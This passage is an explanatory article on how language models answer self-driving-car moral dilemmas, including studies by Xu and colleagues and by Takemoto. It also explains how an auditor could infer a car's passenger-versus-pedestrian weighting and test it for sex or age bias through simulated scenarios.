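The results for GPT-4 are more worrying for a car company. Xu and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how likely GPT-4 is to save the passengers. In one case, six men over 29 are in the car, each with a 60% risk of death, and two men over 29 are on the crossing, each with a 40% risk. If the pedestrians are crossing in the way that GPT-4 treated more favourably, the formula gives a 6% chance that GPT-4 saves the passengers. The chance rises to 17% if the six passengers are women and 36% if they are young men. German law and the EU regulation forbid treating people differently by sex or age in this way. It is unclear whether the favoured way of crossing was the legal one, because the researchers' labels for legal and illegal crossing seem inconsistent.

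These models are old, and newer ones may answer differently. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 versions of language models, from very small ones to some with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most answered 10,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine. For each model, Takemoto measured how strongly nine features affected its choices and compared the results with the averages for human visitors to the Moral Machine.

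Larger models were closer to the human averages, but a model with ten times as many parameters was only about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering also did better, especially small ones, but that is little help in an emergency, when the car has perhaps a second. Size explained only about half of the variation, and Takemoto had to rely on outside estimates for the size of commercial models.

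A model that comes closer to the human averages is not necessarily a better driver. The visitors favoured women over men and executives over homeless people, so a model that matched their choices perfectly would break the law in Germany. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) examines how machine-learning researchers came to use such dilemmas as benchmarks for the ethics of their systems. A benchmark needs a right answer, and people don't agree on one for many of these dilemmas. Takemoto avoids that problem by measuring similarity to people instead of correctness, but a high score on that measure is no reason to put the model in a car.

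All these models read a description and chose an option. They did not have to find the pedestrian in a camera image or control a skidding car, and a model that gives an acceptable answer in text may drive differently. The results are best seen as a reason to test a car's behaviour directly, however its software answers ethical questions.

### How an auditor could find the weights

An auditor can infer the priorities built into a car's software from how the car drives, without reading the code, much as an economist infers what people value from what they buy. The auditor needs a simulator that feeds artificial sensor data to the company's real driving software, and an independent estimate of the risk on each path the car could take.

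If the car swerves partly in the three-path emergency and it minimises a weighted total, its *w* is between 1.17 and 1.5. The auditor then runs a second emergency in which braking gives risks of 0.02 for the passenger and 0.26 for the pedestrian, and swerving gives 0.22 and 0.01. The two paths have equal weighted totals when *w* is 1.25. If the car brakes, its *w* must be between 1.25 and 1.5, and further scenarios can narrow that range.

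The car may be protecting whoever faces the greatest risk, rather than minimising a weighted total. Such a car would also swerve partly in the first emergency, even though it doesn't favour passengers. To tell which rule the car follows, the auditor could offer it two paths. The first carries a risk of 0.10 for the passenger and 0.01 for the pedestrian, and the second carries 0.09 for each. A car that protects the person at greatest risk would pick the second path, while one that minimises a weighted total would pick the first unless it gave the passenger more than eight times the pedestrian's weight.

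Real software is noisier than this, so the auditor would run thousands of scenarios and fit a statistical model. For a choice between braking and swerving, it could be:

log-odds of swerving = *a* − *b* × (risk that swerving adds for the passenger) + *c* × (risk that swerving removes for the pedestrian)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of swerving divided by the chance of braking. The implied weight on the passenger, *w*, is *b* ÷ *c*, so if *b* is 39 and *c* is 30, *w* is 1.3. The constant *a* shows whether the car tends not to swerve, regardless of the risks, as the Swedish participants did when they decided between passengers and pedestrians. An auditor who left out *a* might mistake that tendency for favouritism.

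In the language-model study, Xu and colleagues could not fit this kind of model to the two systems that always saved the pedestrians, because a system that never changes its choice shows only that its weight is beyond some limit. For such a system, the auditor has to keep reducing the danger to one side until the car switches. Decision trees can also help to find thresholds. Those used by Xu and colleagues indicated, for instance, that GPT-4 did not choose to save the passengers unless more than two of them were likely to die.

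To check whether a car's choices depend on forbidden characteristics, the auditor can adapt Takemoto's method. The auditor replaces a woman with a man, or a person who has light skin with one who has dark skin, keeps the rest of each scenario the same, and measures how much the car's choices change on average. The average change should be close to zero. Age is harder to test. A child is shorter, harder to detect and easier to injure, and the EU regulation requires cars to consider vulnerability, so a car that protects children more may simply be estimating harm correctly.

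The weight an auditor infers from the car's behaviour will differ from the company's if the car misjudges risks. This is useful to a regulator because the auditor's weight reflects how the car actually behaves, which is what affects people on the road. To explain the difference, the auditor needs the car's own risk estimates from the same runs. A fully learned system may not produce these estimates, in which case the auditor can report the bias but can't explain it.

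Simulated road users should react as people do, but they did not in the tests of either risk-based planner. Waymo has developed a virtual human driver called ReD to help its robotaxis avoid accidents, according to *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026). Auditors could also test an independent version of such a driver in the same scenarios as the car and compare the two. This would be particularly useful in Britain, where the law compares cars with careful and competent human drivers.

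Most of the audit should be about ordinary driving. Emergencies are rare and hard to simulate well, but every trip shows how much room a car leaves for a cyclist beside a truck, how fast it passes parked vans and whether it drives closer to people when it is running late. The auditor can check this behaviour against records from real streets. The emergency scenarios should be secret and change each time, so that a company cannot train its cars to pass them. Companies also keep updating their software, so the weights an auditor measures may be out of date within months.
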